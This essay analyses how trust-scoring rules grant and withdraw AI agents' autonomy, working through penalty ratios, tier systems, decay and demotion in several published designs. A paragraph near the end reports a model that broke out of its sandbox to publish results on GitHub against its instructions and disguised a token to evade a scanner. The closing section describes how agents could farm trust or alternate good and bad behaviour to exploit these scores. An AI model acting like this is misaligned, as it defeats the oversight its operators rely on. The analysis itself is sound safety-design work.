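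The numbers of approvals and rejections below are calculated from each rule's settings, not reported by its designer. They assume that every action gets a verdict, although an agent that acts alone will get fewer verdicts, and they leave out any fading of old scores.

### Counting every verdict

Suppose the email agent's owner approves its first twelve drafts unchanged, dismisses the thirteenth and approves the next four. Under Schachter's rule, the agent's record changes as follows.

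| After | Alpha, beta | Trust | Uncertainty | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Write drafts |
| 5 approvals | 6, 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 | Write drafts |
| 6 approvals | 7, 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | Send after a delay |
| 12 approvals | 13, 1 | 0.93 | 0.14 | Send at once |
| 1 dismissal | 13, 3 | 0.81 | 0.13 | Send after a delay |
| 4 more approvals | 17, 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | Send at once |

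Trust passes the cut-off of 0.85 after five approvals, but uncertainty falls more slowly, so the agent doesn't gain autonomy until the twelfth. One dismissal then ends that autonomy. Four approvals restore it, but it would take 26 to bring trust back to 0.93.

To hold a score of 0.85, an agent needs an alpha at least 5.67 times its beta. A dismissal adds 2 to beta, which raises the required alpha by 11.3. After twelve approvals, the agent has an alpha of 13 and needs only 5.7, but one dismissal raises the requirement to 17 and leaves it 4 short. Dismissals also delay an agent that doesn't have any autonomy yet. To send email on its own, it needs 12 approvals with no dismissals, 16 with one, and 28 with two.

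The margin grows with every approval. After 85 straight approvals, the score is 0.99, and one dismissal lowers it only to 0.97. The owner would have to dismiss eight drafts in a row to end the agent's autonomy, or fifteen if approvals and dismissals counted equally. Schachter's remark that one failure is enough to erode trust therefore holds for his own rule only while the record is short. A single dismissal ends the agent's autonomy after twelve to fifteen straight approvals, but not after sixteen or more.

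Earlier dismissals also reduce the number of further dismissals an agent can receive before it loses its autonomy. In two of Schachter's examples, an agent that handles expense reports has counts of (48, 2), and one that handles support tickets has counts of (85, 8). The support agent has many more approvals, but both agents would lose their autonomy on the fourth dismissal in a row.

A large margin is a drawback if the agent gets worse. Suppose an update to the AI model ruins the agent's writing, and the owner starts dismissing every second draft. An agent with 85 straight approvals would lose its autonomy after about 15 more drafts, while one with 1,000 would keep it for about 190. That delay is a good reason for Schachter to let old verdicts fade.

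### Moving by fixed steps

In Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, an agent's score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.01 for each successful action and falls by 0.05 for each denial. Above 0.7, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt on borderline actions. Below 0.3, a person must approve everything it does. Nomotic's *Configuration Reference* limits the score to between 0.05 and 0.95.

The software, rather than a person, usually denies an action. If a person then overrules the denial, that does not change the score, so the agent still loses 0.05 for an action that somebody has judged acceptable. Nomotic's reasoning is that the software correctly identified a risk and the person chose to accept it. That may often be true, but it doesn't account for mistaken denials.

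Twenty clean actions raise a new agent's trust from 0.5 to 0.7, and the 21st raises it above 0.7. Each denial along the way adds six actions to the total, counting the denied action and the five clean ones needed to make up the loss. The table gives the average pace for agents of different quality.

| Share of actions allowed | Average change per action | Actions to get from 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
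| 100% | +0.010 | 20 |
| 95% | +0.007 | 29 |
| 90% | +0.004 | 50 |
| 85% | +0.001 | 200 |
| 83.3% | 0 | No steady rise |
| 80% | −0.002 | Falls to 0.3 after about 100 |

The score tends to fall when an agent's approval rate is below 83.3% and rise towards the ceiling when it is above. An agent can therefore have nearly one action in six denied and still gain trust on average. Close to the break-even rate, chance affects the score more than the agent's quality does. Over 200 actions, an agent with an 85% approval rate would typically gain or lose more than 0.2 by chance alone.

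A fixed-step score mostly shows whether an agent is above or below the break-even rate. Well above that rate, the score changes little with how good the agent is. In the long run, an agent with 99% approval would average about 0.95 and one with 90% about 0.91, although the second has ten times as many denials. Under Schachter's rule, the same two agents would settle at 0.98 and 0.82.

The ceiling also limits how much a good record can protect an agent. The score reaches 0.95 after 45 clean actions, and further clean actions don't raise it. From there, five denials in a row lower it to 0.70, which is no longer above the cut-off. If half the agent's actions suddenly went wrong, it would lose its high-trust status after about 13 actions, however long its clean record. In this respect, fixed steps are safer than Schachter's counts would be without fading.

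Losing all autonomy takes longer. A new agent falls below 0.3 after five straight denials, and an agent at the ceiling does so after fourteen. Nomotic's second *Configuration Reference*, which covers project files, includes an "ultra strict" preset that starts agents at 0.4, so three denials are enough.

### Five to one, or fifty?

Nomotic describes its rule as 5 to 1, but its list of events suggests a lower ratio. An agent gains 0.01 when the software allows an action and another 0.005 when the action succeeds. If both apply, an allowed action that succeeds adds 0.015, and the ratio is about 3.3 to 1. A new agent's score would then reach 0.7 after 14 such actions, and it would rise on average as long as the software allowed more than 76.9% of the agent's actions. Nomotic's *Verifiable Trust* lists the same two gains but still puts recovery from a denial at five successful actions, although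 four would be enough with both gains.

When a person reviews an action, a refusal could count 10 times as much as an approval. Nomotic's *Trust Model* adds 0.005 to an agent's score when the software escalates an action and a person approves it. An agent that had to ask about every action would need 40 approvals to get from 0.5 to 0.7. If a refusal subtracts the usual 0.05, the person would have to approve more than 90.9% of its proposals for its score to rise. The agent would thus have to meet a higher standard than one whose actions only the software checks.

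The larger problem is that Nomotic's reason for its 5 to 1 ratio, taken literally, supports a ratio of 50 to 1. The company says the ratio reflects the actual asymmetry of risk, because one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successful actions prevent. At 50 to 1, a denial would lower an agent's trust score by 0.50, enough to take it from the ceiling to below where it started. Only agents with more than 98.0% of their actions allowed would gain trust in the long run, compared with 83.3% under the actual ratio.

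The two numbers could be consistent if serious violations were rare. If one denial in ten was for an action that bad and the other nine were for harmless ones, the average harm would be 5 and the ratio would be right. But Nomotic doesn't estimate how often denials are for serious violations, and its rule deducts the same 0.05 for every denial, so an agent that tries to delete a customer database loses no more trust than one that oversteps a minor limit.

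### Averaging old and new results

A score can also be a moving average, in which each verdict pulls it part of the way towards 1 or 0. To penalize rejections more heavily, the designer uses a larger fraction for them. In an invented version, an approval closes 2% of the gap between the score and 1, and a rejection removes 20% of the score:

after an approval, new score = score + 0.02 × (1 − score)

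after a rejection, new score = score − 0.20 × score.

The more trusted an agent is, the more trust it loses from a rejection and the less it gains from an approval. At a trust score of 0.5, an approval adds 0.01 and a rejection subtracts 0.10. At 0.9, an approval adds 0.002 and a rejection subtracts 0.18.

With a cut-off of 0.85, a new agent would need 60 straight approvals to act alone. A rejection at that point would cut its score to 0.68, and it would need 38 more approvals to get back to the cut-off. If the rejection came after 85 straight approvals instead, the score would fall from 0.91 to 0.73, and the agent would need 30 approvals to recover. Even a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.80, which is below the cut-off, so no record is long enough to let an agent keep acting alone after a rejection. This rule fits Schachter's description of trust much better than his own rule does.

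If the reviewer approves 95% of the agent's drafts, its score eventually averages about 0.66, and at 99% it averages about 0.91. Weighted Beta counts would reach the same averages with a penalty ratio of 10, which is the ratio between the two fractions. But Beta counts move less as the record grows, while the moving average keeps reacting as strongly as it did at the start. With 99% approval, the agent would spend roughly a quarter of its time below the cut-off, recovering from the occasional rejection.

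The order of the verdicts also affects the moving average. Starting from 0.5, after nineteen approvals and one rejection, it ends at 0.59 if the rejection comes first and 0.53 if it comes last. From the same start, Schachter's counts give 0.87 and Nomotic's steps give 0.64 in either order.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, studied the same kind of update as a model of how people and animals learn from rewards. They simulated populations of 1,000 learners that repeatedly chose between two options. In each of 200 generations, the learners that chose worst left no descendants and the best left two. When one option paid off 25% of the time and the other 75%, every run ended with learners that reacted more strongly to success than to failure. When the rates were 45% and 95%, 64% of the runs favoured a stronger reaction to failure.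 Hoxha and colleagues explain that learning more from the rarer outcome generally helps.

This may not support a heavier penalty for rejections, even though most agents' proposals get approved, because the learners only had to pick the better of two options. A distorted estimate can help with that if it separates the options more clearly. But an owner deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to send contracts has to compare it with a fixed standard, and the same distortion could mislead her.

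### The rules side by side

The table shows each rule applied to an agent that has just earned autonomy and to one with 85 straight approvals. For Nomotic, "autonomy" means a score above 0.7. The other columns use a cut-off of 0.85, and both kinds of Beta counts also require uncertainty to be within Schachter's limit.

| | Beta counts, double penalty | Beta counts, equal weights | Fixed steps, +0.01 and −0.05 | Moving average, 2% and 20% |
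|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight approvals to gain autonomy | 12 | 12 | 21 | 60 |
| Straight rejections to lose it immediately afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals to regain it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 38 |
| Straight rejections to lose it after 85 approvals | 8 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Approvals to regain it | 11 | 5 | 1 | 30 |

Recovery is quick under Beta counts and fixed steps because an agent loses its autonomy as soon as its score falls below the cut-off, when the score has only a short way to rise. In the most extreme case, shown in the fourth column, an agent that has just had five actions denied in a row is back above 0.7 after one approval, though it would need 25 to return to the ceiling.

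### A penalty ratio as a target error rate

In a fixed-step rule, the score holds steady when the average gain equals the average loss. With a penalty ratio of k, that happens at an approval rate of k / (k + 1), regardless of step size. Choosing k therefore sets the acceptable error rate at 1 / (k + 1). The formula is the same as for the cost-based threshold, with k in place of R.

Psychologists use this relationship to measure how well people hear or see. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed a test in which the signal gets one step weaker after each correct answer and three steps stronger after each wrong one. Wherever the test starts, it moves towards the signal level at which the person is right 75% of the time, because the steps balance there (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). A different ratio of step sizes would target a different percentage.

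*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a similar statistical method for keeping forecasts reliable when conditions change. A program predicts a range for each new value, such as a stock's volatility the next day, and is meant to miss no more than a chosen share of the time. It makes the next range slightly narrower after each correct prediction and widens it by more after each miss.

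If the target error rate is a and the overall step size is g, a success moves the program's setting by g × a and a miss moves it back by g × (1 − a). With a target of 10%, a miss moves the setting nine times as far as a success. Nomotic's steps of 0.01 and 0.05 fit the same formula, with g = 0.06 and a = 1/6.

Gibbs and Candès prove that their program's error rate approaches the target in the long run for any sequence of data. If the setting starts at 0.5 and g = 0.06, their bound implies that the error rate is within about one percentage point of the target after 1,000 predictions. In their test on stock prices, a program with a fixed setting missed far too often when predicting for Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive program stayed near its target.

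A trust score comes with no such guarantee. In the hearing test, a weaker signal leads to more mistakes, and in the forecasting program, a narrower range leads to more misses, so each adjustment eventually corrects itself. But a rise in the email agent's score doesn't change the quality of its drafts. If the software denies 1% of an agent's actions, the agent's score rises to the ceiling and stays there, and the denial rate remains 1%.

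That changes if the owner gives the agent harder work as its score rises. She might start it on lunch confirmations, then add customer complaints and finally contracts. The score would then work like the hearing test, and under a 5 to 1 rule she would keep moving the agent on to harder work until about one action in six was wrong. If she wants to expand its duties this way, she should choose k based on the error rate she can accept on the hardest work.

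Published rules imply quite different targets. ACGP's *Trust System* is part of a protocol for governing AI agents. *Trust Scoring* describes software that uses a scale of 0 to 1,000 points to decide which agents run first. The last column below assumes that the listed failure is the only kind that occurs.

| Rule and type of failure | Gain per success | Loss per failure | Ratio | Success rate at which the score holds steady |
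|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Scoring*, error | 15 | 50 | 3.3 | 76.9% |
| ACGP, a person overrides the agent | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 80.0% |
| Nomotic, denial | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 83.3% |
| ACGP, blocked action | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 83.3% |
| *Trust Scoring*, timeout | 15 | 80 | 5.3 | 84.2% |
| ACGP, tripwire violation | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 88.2% |
| Nomotic's "fifty" taken literally | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 98.0% |

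A 77% success rate may be good enough for deciding which agent runs first, since a failed task can often run again, but it would be a low standard for sending contracts. ACGP's rule also reduces trust in the agent less after a person's override than after a blocked action, although the person may know more about what the owner wanted.

### How large should the steps be?

ACGP and Nomotic use the same 5 to 1 ratio for blocked actions, but ACGP's steps are twice as large. Under ACGP, an agent gets from 0.5 to 0.7 in ten successes instead of twenty, and one blocked action undoes half of that progress. The ratio determines which agents' scores rise in the long run, and the step size determines how quickly they rise and how much they fluctuate.

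Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. In their analysis, the best step size grows with the square root of how much conditions change from one prediction to the next, so changes four times as large would justify steps twice as large. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how large the changes will be. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to step size, because the program adapts slowly with small steps and can swing between ranges that are too wide and too narrow with large ones.

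When the best step size is unclear, it may be better to err towards large steps. Kaernbach simulated 10,000 hearing tests for each of several step sizes and found that steps somewhat too large did less harm than steps somewhat too small, which left short tests far from the right level. Similarly, the learners that Hoxha and colleagues simulated evolved to learn faster when they had only five tries at each pair of options. But a score that jumps around can briefly give a poor agent permission to send contracts, whereas an unnecessarily long hearing test does no damage. An owner could use large steps for lunches and small ones for contracts, or require a higher score for contracts.

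### Has anyone compared penalty ratios?

No published experiment appears to have compared penalty ratios at an approval gate. The closest is *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), which simulated groups of competing AI agents that could report each other for breaking rules. The agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half were bad actors that the researchers had either trained on harmful data or instructed to win at all costs.

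Each agent's reputation as a reporter started at Beta counts of alpha = 2 and beta = 1. A valid report added 1 to alpha. A false report added k to beta the first time, 2k the second time, 3k the third, and so on. Reports from agents with a good reputation were more likely to trigger a check, and the system removed any agent found guilty in a check.

Ye and Steinhardt tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 in nine settings and measured how much better than chance the system was at removing bad agents while keeping good ones. k = 3 worked best in six settings, k = 5 in two and k = 7 in one. They conclude that the extra penalty is necessary, since k = 1 was never best.

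Ye and Steinhardt's results support a more limited conclusion. k = 1 never came first, but it beat k = 5 in five of the nine settings and also beat k = 7 in five. Each result came from only four simulation runs. In one chatbot setting, k = 3 scored 3.13 in this comparison and 3.93 in the main experiment, which used eight runs. That difference of 0.8 for the same rule is larger than many of the differences between values of k. They attribute the wins for k = 5 and k = 7 to chance, but chance could also explain some of the wins for k = 3.

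Even with k = 1, the penalty for the second false report is twice that for the first, so no version in this comparison treats mistakes and successes equally. In the main experiment, the escalating rule with k = 3 did better than equal counting in ten of twelve settings. That comparison changes two things at once, and neither experiment tests a constant penalty like Schachter's.

With a constant penalty, the score settles at a level that depends on the error rate. Ye and Steinhardt show that with an escalating penalty, the score of any agent with a steady error rate eventually falls to zero. At k = 3, an agent that is right 99% of the time would have a score of 0.96 after 100 verdicts, 0.86 after 1,000 and 0.40 after 10,000. An escalating penalty might suit a simulation of fifteen rounds, but an email assistant that works for years would lose its autonomy even if its error rate never rose.

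*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) compares a different kind of asymmetric rule with a symmetric one. The asymmetric rule gives an agent one of six levels of authority based on a readiness score that combines trust, stability and risk. The agent moves up a level only after three consecutive readings clearly above the next boundary, but drops at once if its readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single step. The symmetric rule requires three consecutive readings in both directions.

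On 100 simulated records in which the agent suddenly got worse and later recovered, the asymmetric rule reduced the agent's authority immediately, while the symmetric rule took two steps longer. The asymmetric rule also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 steps compared with 17.1. The drawback was that 55.5% of its promotions after the recovery began came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

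When the same decline took between 5 and 20 steps, the advantage disappeared. Few of the individual drops exceeded 0.10, so the asymmetric rule usually did not react. It left the agent with more authority than its readiness justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the period of decline, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule. Shihab and colleagues did not vary a penalty ratio, but their result shows that a rule designed to withdraw trust quickly can be slower than a symmetric one when an agent gets worse gradually.

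## How do demotion, promotion and forgetting change the pace?

An owner can make autonomy slow to earn and quick to lose without weighting rejections more than approvals. Suppose she lets the email agent send on its own only while she has approved all of its last 50 drafts. Approvals and dismissals count equally, but one dismissal removes the agent's autonomy until she has approved 50 more drafts. If every draft gets a verdict, an agent with a 99% approval rate can send on its own about 61% of the time (0.99 to the fiftieth power), and one with a 95% rate about 8%.

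In several published designs, much of the asymmetry between rejections and approvals comes from rules like this for moving between tiers. The probabilities and waiting times below are calculated from the rules, unless a designer is named as reporting them.

### AWS's tiers

The graduated-autonomy design from AWS gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its latest 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

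| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Anything; people audit afterwards |

To move up, an agent has to keep its score above the next level's entry threshold for the whole 50-action window. It moves down at once if its score drops out of its current level's range, if its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or if the software detects a prompt injection (text that tries to give the agent hostile instructions). A run of poor actions can therefore delay a promotion by about 100 actions, because those actions lower the score until they leave the window, and the score then has to stay high for another 50.

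The 5-point gap between entering and leaving a tier is an example of hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has a similar gap, which keeps it from switching constantly. AWS claims that the gap prevents an agent at a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers, but the 50-action wait probably does more to prevent this. If the score were a plain approval rate, three more rejections in the window would lower it from 96 to 90. For an agent with a long-run approval rate of 93%, chance alone typically moves the rate over 50 drafts by about 3.6 points.

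Rejections affect the score only by capping its safety component. If operators reject 30% of proposals, safety is capped at 70. Safety is a fifth of the total, so an otherwise perfect agent would still score 94, which is too low to enter the top tier but high enough to stay there. Rejections alone would not drop the agent from that tier until they passed 45%.

The separate minimum for safety therefore matters far more than the weighted score, and AWS does not give its value. With a minimum of 80, an agent would lose its tier once operators rejected more than 20% of its proposals. With a minimum of 95, 6% would be enough. The limit also has little to work with in the top tier, where people audit actions afterwards and have few proposals to reject. (The design does contain one double penalty, for failures in which the agent was overconfident.)

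In the rule that Shihab and colleagues simulated, demotions and promotions differ in size as well as speed. After a sharp drop in readiness, the agent falls straight to the level its score supports, but each promotion raises it by only one level. Only a sharp drop can lower the level, so the rule missed most of the gradual declines described earlier. AWS's rule avoids this because the agent loses its tier whenever its score leaves the range, even if the score fell gradually.

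### One error or an error rate?

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe an agent that learns a professional's way of working and gains autonomy one skill at a time. Their software automatically demotes a skill if the share of outputs a person has to correct rises above a limit. They chose a rate rather than a single error so that ordinary variation would not repeatedly move the agent between tiers.

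The table compares a rule that demotes an agent for any rejection with one that demotes it if the owner rejects more than 10% of 50 drafts.

| Agent's approval rate | Chance of demotion within 50 drafts, any rejection | Chance of demotion after 50 drafts, more than 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | about 0.001% |
| 95% | 92% | 4% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 38% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 95% |

The single-error rule demotes almost every agent and hardly distinguishes a 95% agent from an 80% one. It also demotes agents for the reviewer's mistakes. If the owner wrongly dismisses 3% of acceptable drafts, a perfect agent has a 78% chance of demotion within 50 drafts.

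A rule based on a rate takes longer to react, though. If a faulty update ruined every draft, an agent with a clean record would produce six bad ones before the 10% rule demoted it. Six bad drafts in the owner's inbox do little harm, but sending six contracts to the wrong clients could do serious harm. Rates are also unreliable for rare tasks. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running computer networks that demotes an agent for one category of incident if its failure rate in that category exceeds a threshold within a set period. If only two of those incidents occur in that period, a single failure makes the rate 50%, so a rule like this needs a minimum number of cases.

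Combining the two triggers solves part of the problem. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, demotes an agent immediately after a critical error, but for ordinary errors it waits until the error rate has exceeded the limit for two consecutive work cycles. Immediate demotion can be justified both by the harm a critical error does and by how strongly it suggests that the agent is unreliable. If reliable agents leak a password once in 100,000 actions and unreliable ones once in 1,000, a leak is 100 times as likely if the agent is unreliable, which is stronger evidence than a dismissed draft usually provides.

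### Who decides on a promotion?

In Weber and Taneja's system, software can demote an agent, but a promotion also needs a person's recorded authorization. *The Agentic Company OS* divides these decisions the same way. *HAIF* lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval, while the three steps of promotion take at least 3, 5 and 8 cycles respectively.

This division makes sense because a late demotion can do more harm than a late promotion. If a promotion waits until Monday, the owner reviews a few more drafts, but if a demotion waits, the agent may spend the weekend sending bad email. The owner's authorization adds little if she looks only at the approval rate, which the software has already checked. It is more useful if she has information the software lacks, such as that she stopped reading the drafts last week or that the next tier includes contracts.

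*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, also lets only people promote an agent. Its introduction allows automatic reductions in authority after strongly negative events, but its detailed rules permit them only in the mildest category, "advisory". Anything more urgent requires a person's approval, so an operator who followed the detailed rules would be slower to demote an agent in urgent cases than in mild ones.

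Weber and Taneja require an agent's correction rate to be below a limit and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier before the agent can be promoted. The second condition is flawed because an agent that needed no corrections from the start can never meet it, since its rate cannot fall below zero, while an agent whose rate fell from 20% to 2% can. It also gets easier to meet after a demotion, because the bad outputs that led to the demotion make the next good ones count as an improvement. Accepting any rate below the limit, whether or not it has improved, would fix this. Weber and Taneja's pilot study compared the quality of the agent's outputs under different methods and did not test the promotion rules.

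How long a record should be depends on the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes a practitioner's cut-off of 95% unedited approvals because no measurement supports it. It recommends deciding what level of performance would justify more autonomy, then collecting enough verdicts to detect that level. It also accepts that, for some actions, even a spotless record of their own will never justify autonomy.

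By the earlier arithmetic, the email agent must be right 66.7% of the time for lunches and 98.0% of the time for contracts. Suppose the owner wants a run of straight approvals long enough that an agent exactly at the required level would have less than a 5% chance of completing it. Eight approvals are enough for lunches, but contracts need about 150. A 50-action window like AWS's is much longer than lunches require and much too short for contracts, since an agent that gets 5% of contracts wrong still has an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right.

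### What happens to an idle score?

Some designs also change an agent's trust while it does nothing. Schachter's software checks every score daily and multiplies alpha and beta by 0.95 if the score has had no update in the past week. It never lets either number fall below 1. This mostly raises uncertainty and has little effect on the trust estimate itself. An agent that has just earned the right to send email, with an alpha of 13 and a beta of 1, loses that right after about nine idle days. An agent with 85 straight approvals keeps it for about six weeks.

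The same rule releases agents from the Restricted tier. Suppose the owner approves four of an agent's drafts and dismisses four, which gives counts of (5, 9). The agent can no longer propose anything, so it gets no verdicts, and after a week its counts begin to shrink.

| Days of decay | Alpha, beta | Trust | Uncertainty | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 9 | 0.36 | 0.14 | Restricted |
| 20 | 1.79, 3.23 | 0.36 | 0.399 | Restricted |
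| 21 | 1.70, 3.07 | 0.36 | 0.42 | Draft |
| 21, then one approval | 2.70, 3.07 | 0.47 | 0.35 | Restricted |
| 43, with no verdicts | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Draft |

The agent leaves the Restricted tier on day 21 because the tier requires uncertainty below 0.40, and the agent's uncertainty is no longer that low. Its trust has not changed, and it has not performed any better. Its return to drafting may be very short, because the first verdict, even an approval, lowers its uncertainty again and sends it back to Restricted. By day 43, its record is the same as a new agent's.

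Releasing the agent without evidence risks only the owner's time, because she still has to approve everything it does in the Draft tier. In return, the agent gets a chance to show whether it has improved. Saorsa Labs, which publishes code for peer-to-peer networks, gives computers a similar second chance. Its software blocks any computer whose trust score falls below 0.15, but lets idle scores drift towards 0.5, at a rate chosen so that even a computer with a score of zero is unblocked after three days. One more failure blocks the computer again. A computer that always fails would then get another try roughly every eight and a half hours, which is an easy way to find out whether somebody has repaired it.

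Forgetting is riskier if it restores permission to act. In Nomotic's system, an idle agent's trust moves "toward baseline" by 0.01 an hour, so a score of 0.8 falls to 0.5 in about 30 hours. The documentation describes only this fall, but if low scores also rise, five idle hours would erase the penalty for a denial. An agent below 0.3 needs a person's approval for every action. Starting from 0.25, it would pass 0.3 in a little over five idle hours, and the software could then allow some of its actions without that approval.

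At Nomotic's default rate, forgetting can affect an agent's score more than the verdicts do. A score of 0.95 would fall to 0.5 after 45 idle hours, so an office agent that is idle from Friday evening to Monday morning would start every week with no more trust than an unknown agent. A badly behaved agent with a score of 0.05 would also return to 0.5 over the weekend if scores drift upwards as well. On an ordinary night, 16 idle hours would lower a trusted agent's score by 0.16, and it would need 16 successful actions the next day to recover. Operators can change the rate, and an office would have good reason to do so.

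Sato's draft is much slower, halving the distance between a score and the 0.5 baseline after 30 to 60 idle days, depending on what the score measures. It is unclear about recovery, because one clause forbids a score to rise without new evidence, while another lets a score below the baseline rise towards it. Decay also doesn't remove authority by itself. In Sato's invented example, an agent's overall score falls from 0.87 to 0.71 during a 45-day gap, but the agent keeps the same authority.

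*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a simpler principle, that expired evidence cannot support a promotion. An owner could apply it by letting old approvals expire, but not letting the agent act alone because old approvals or dismissals have expired.

### Has time passed, or has the agent changed?

Forgetting is useful because an agent may have changed since its record was built. A company can replace the model, rewrite the instructions or connect new tools while the agent keeps its name and score. *The Agentic Company OS* notes that a new model version can make behaviour worse. A new version can also improve behaviour, so old failures should count for less over time, as should old successes. Shrinking both counts by the same proportion works well because it leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it less certain.

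An agent's record can also become a poor guide to its next answer when the work changes, even if no time has passed. In the pilot by Weber and Taneja, requests on an unfamiliar topic lowered the agent's score for giving a clear, realistic next step to 0.77, and switching to a different method of generating answers raised it to 0.905. The size of the effect is uncertain because another AI model did the scoring, on only 40 prompts.

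Schachter reports that forgetting caught a real regression. After a provider updated its model, one agent's emails to publishers got worse, and the agent fell from Auto-Execute to Draft within two weeks. His rule as stated doesn't explain the demotion well, because it affects only scores with no recent updates. If people were still giving verdicts on the emails, the score did not fade, and their dismissals must have lowered it. If the agent was sending emails on its own and getting no verdicts, the score would have faded even if the emails had been excellent.

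The rule also has no effect on the agents that need it most. An agent with 1,000 straight approvals that stays in regular use keeps its whole record, and as calculated earlier, it could get every second draft wrong for about 190 drafts before losing its autonomy. Multiplying both counts by 0.98 at every verdict would cut that to about eight drafts. But the record would then hold the equivalent of only about 50 verdicts, too few to confirm that an agent is reliable enough for contracts. An owner who wants both fast detection and strong evidence could keep two scores, one with a short memory for demotion and one with a long memory for promotion.

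Responding to changes directly avoids some of this compromise. Schachter has a separate mechanism that raises uncertainty whenever the underlying model changes. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, reruns old tasks and demotes the agent if the results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) treats changes to an agent's memory or how it delegates work as possible grounds for invalidating its permissions, even if its declared capabilities stay the same. AWS tests each new version before release. If safety later falls below the minimum, it demotes the agent and restores the last stable version. All of these depend on somebody noticing the change or its effects, so slow forgetting is still a reasonable precaution against unannounced changes.

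OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused a model's access and later restored it on the evidence of tests. The model was built to work alone for long periods, and a limited group inside the company was using it. Told to post its results only to Slack, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it) and published the results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised an access token to get past a scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored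 limited access. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but it gives no catch rates, and the replays could not guarantee that the model would attempt the same things again.

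## Can an agent exploit the rule, or be trapped by it?

A trust score reflects only the actions an agent takes and somebody judges. An agent can build a high score on easy work before it attempts something dangerous, or get stuck with a low score because it has no way to add to its record. The figures for the email agent below are calculated from the published rules, but the details of its work are invented.

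### Five lookups for one contract

Nomotic claims that its 5 to 1 penalty prevents "trust farming", in which an agent rapidly carries out low-risk actions to build trust for a single high-risk one. Suppose a new agent looks up 21 calendar entries, which takes its score above 0.7, and then tries to email a contract to the wrong client. The penalty has not slowed the agent's rise, because none of its actions has been denied. If the software blocks the email, the agent loses 0.05 and earns it back with five more lookups. If the software lets the email through, the agent gains trust and loses some only if a person later revokes the approval.

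The ratio therefore sets how much easy work an agent must do after a bad action to make up for it. At 50 to 1, that would be fifty lookups, which a program can get through in minutes. A higher ratio deters an agent only if the burden of the easy work outweighs the gain from the bad action, and lookups take software almost no effort.

Other parts of Nomotic's design protect better against farming. High trust affects only borderline decisions, and individual checks can veto an action. The software also deducts trust when an agent's behaviour drifts from its usual pattern, even if the agent has broken no rule. But in ambiguous cases the software is more lenient with an agent whose score has been rising, and a farming agent's score rises until it does harm.

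An agent can end up in the same position without planning to. If its owner has it confirm forty lunches for every contract it handles, its score will mostly reflect how well it confirms lunches.

### Cheats with good reputations

Researchers who design trust scores for online markets have studied this problem for two decades. *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) analyses a "con-man" who cooperates until his score reaches a chosen level, cheats once, and repeats. It proves that he can continue indefinitely against four kinds of trust score, including equally weighted Beta counts. If he cheats whenever his Beta score reaches T, he needs T / (1 − T) honest deals to return to T after each cheat, however often he has cheated before. That is 4 deals at a score of 0.8 and 19 at 0.95.

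Schachter's double penalty would double those numbers without making them grow from one cheat to the next. Salehi-Abari and White also examined a score that already has separate rates for gains and losses. The con-man needed 3 honest deals per cheat when the loss rate was twice the gain rate, and 18 when it was 14 times the gain rate.

Their own rule makes each cheat take longer to recover from than the last by shrinking later gains and enlarging later losses. Under their formula, with a starting gain rate of 10% and a loss rate of 20%, an agent needs 4, 8, 15, 30 and 66 honest deals to recover from its first five cheats. But an honest agent needs just as many to recover from its mistakes. If one draft in 50 is bad, the agent makes its fifth mistake after about 250 drafts, and it then has a 74% chance of making another before it completes the 66 good drafts it needs.

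Network engineers call this alternation between good and bad behaviour an on-off attack. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015) describes the dilemma it creates. A trust system has to let honest devices recover from temporary errors, but an attacker can then disguise misconduct as error. Trust scores can still help. In simulations reported in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006), a trust system with defences against several attacks significantly improved the network's throughput and detected malicious devices.

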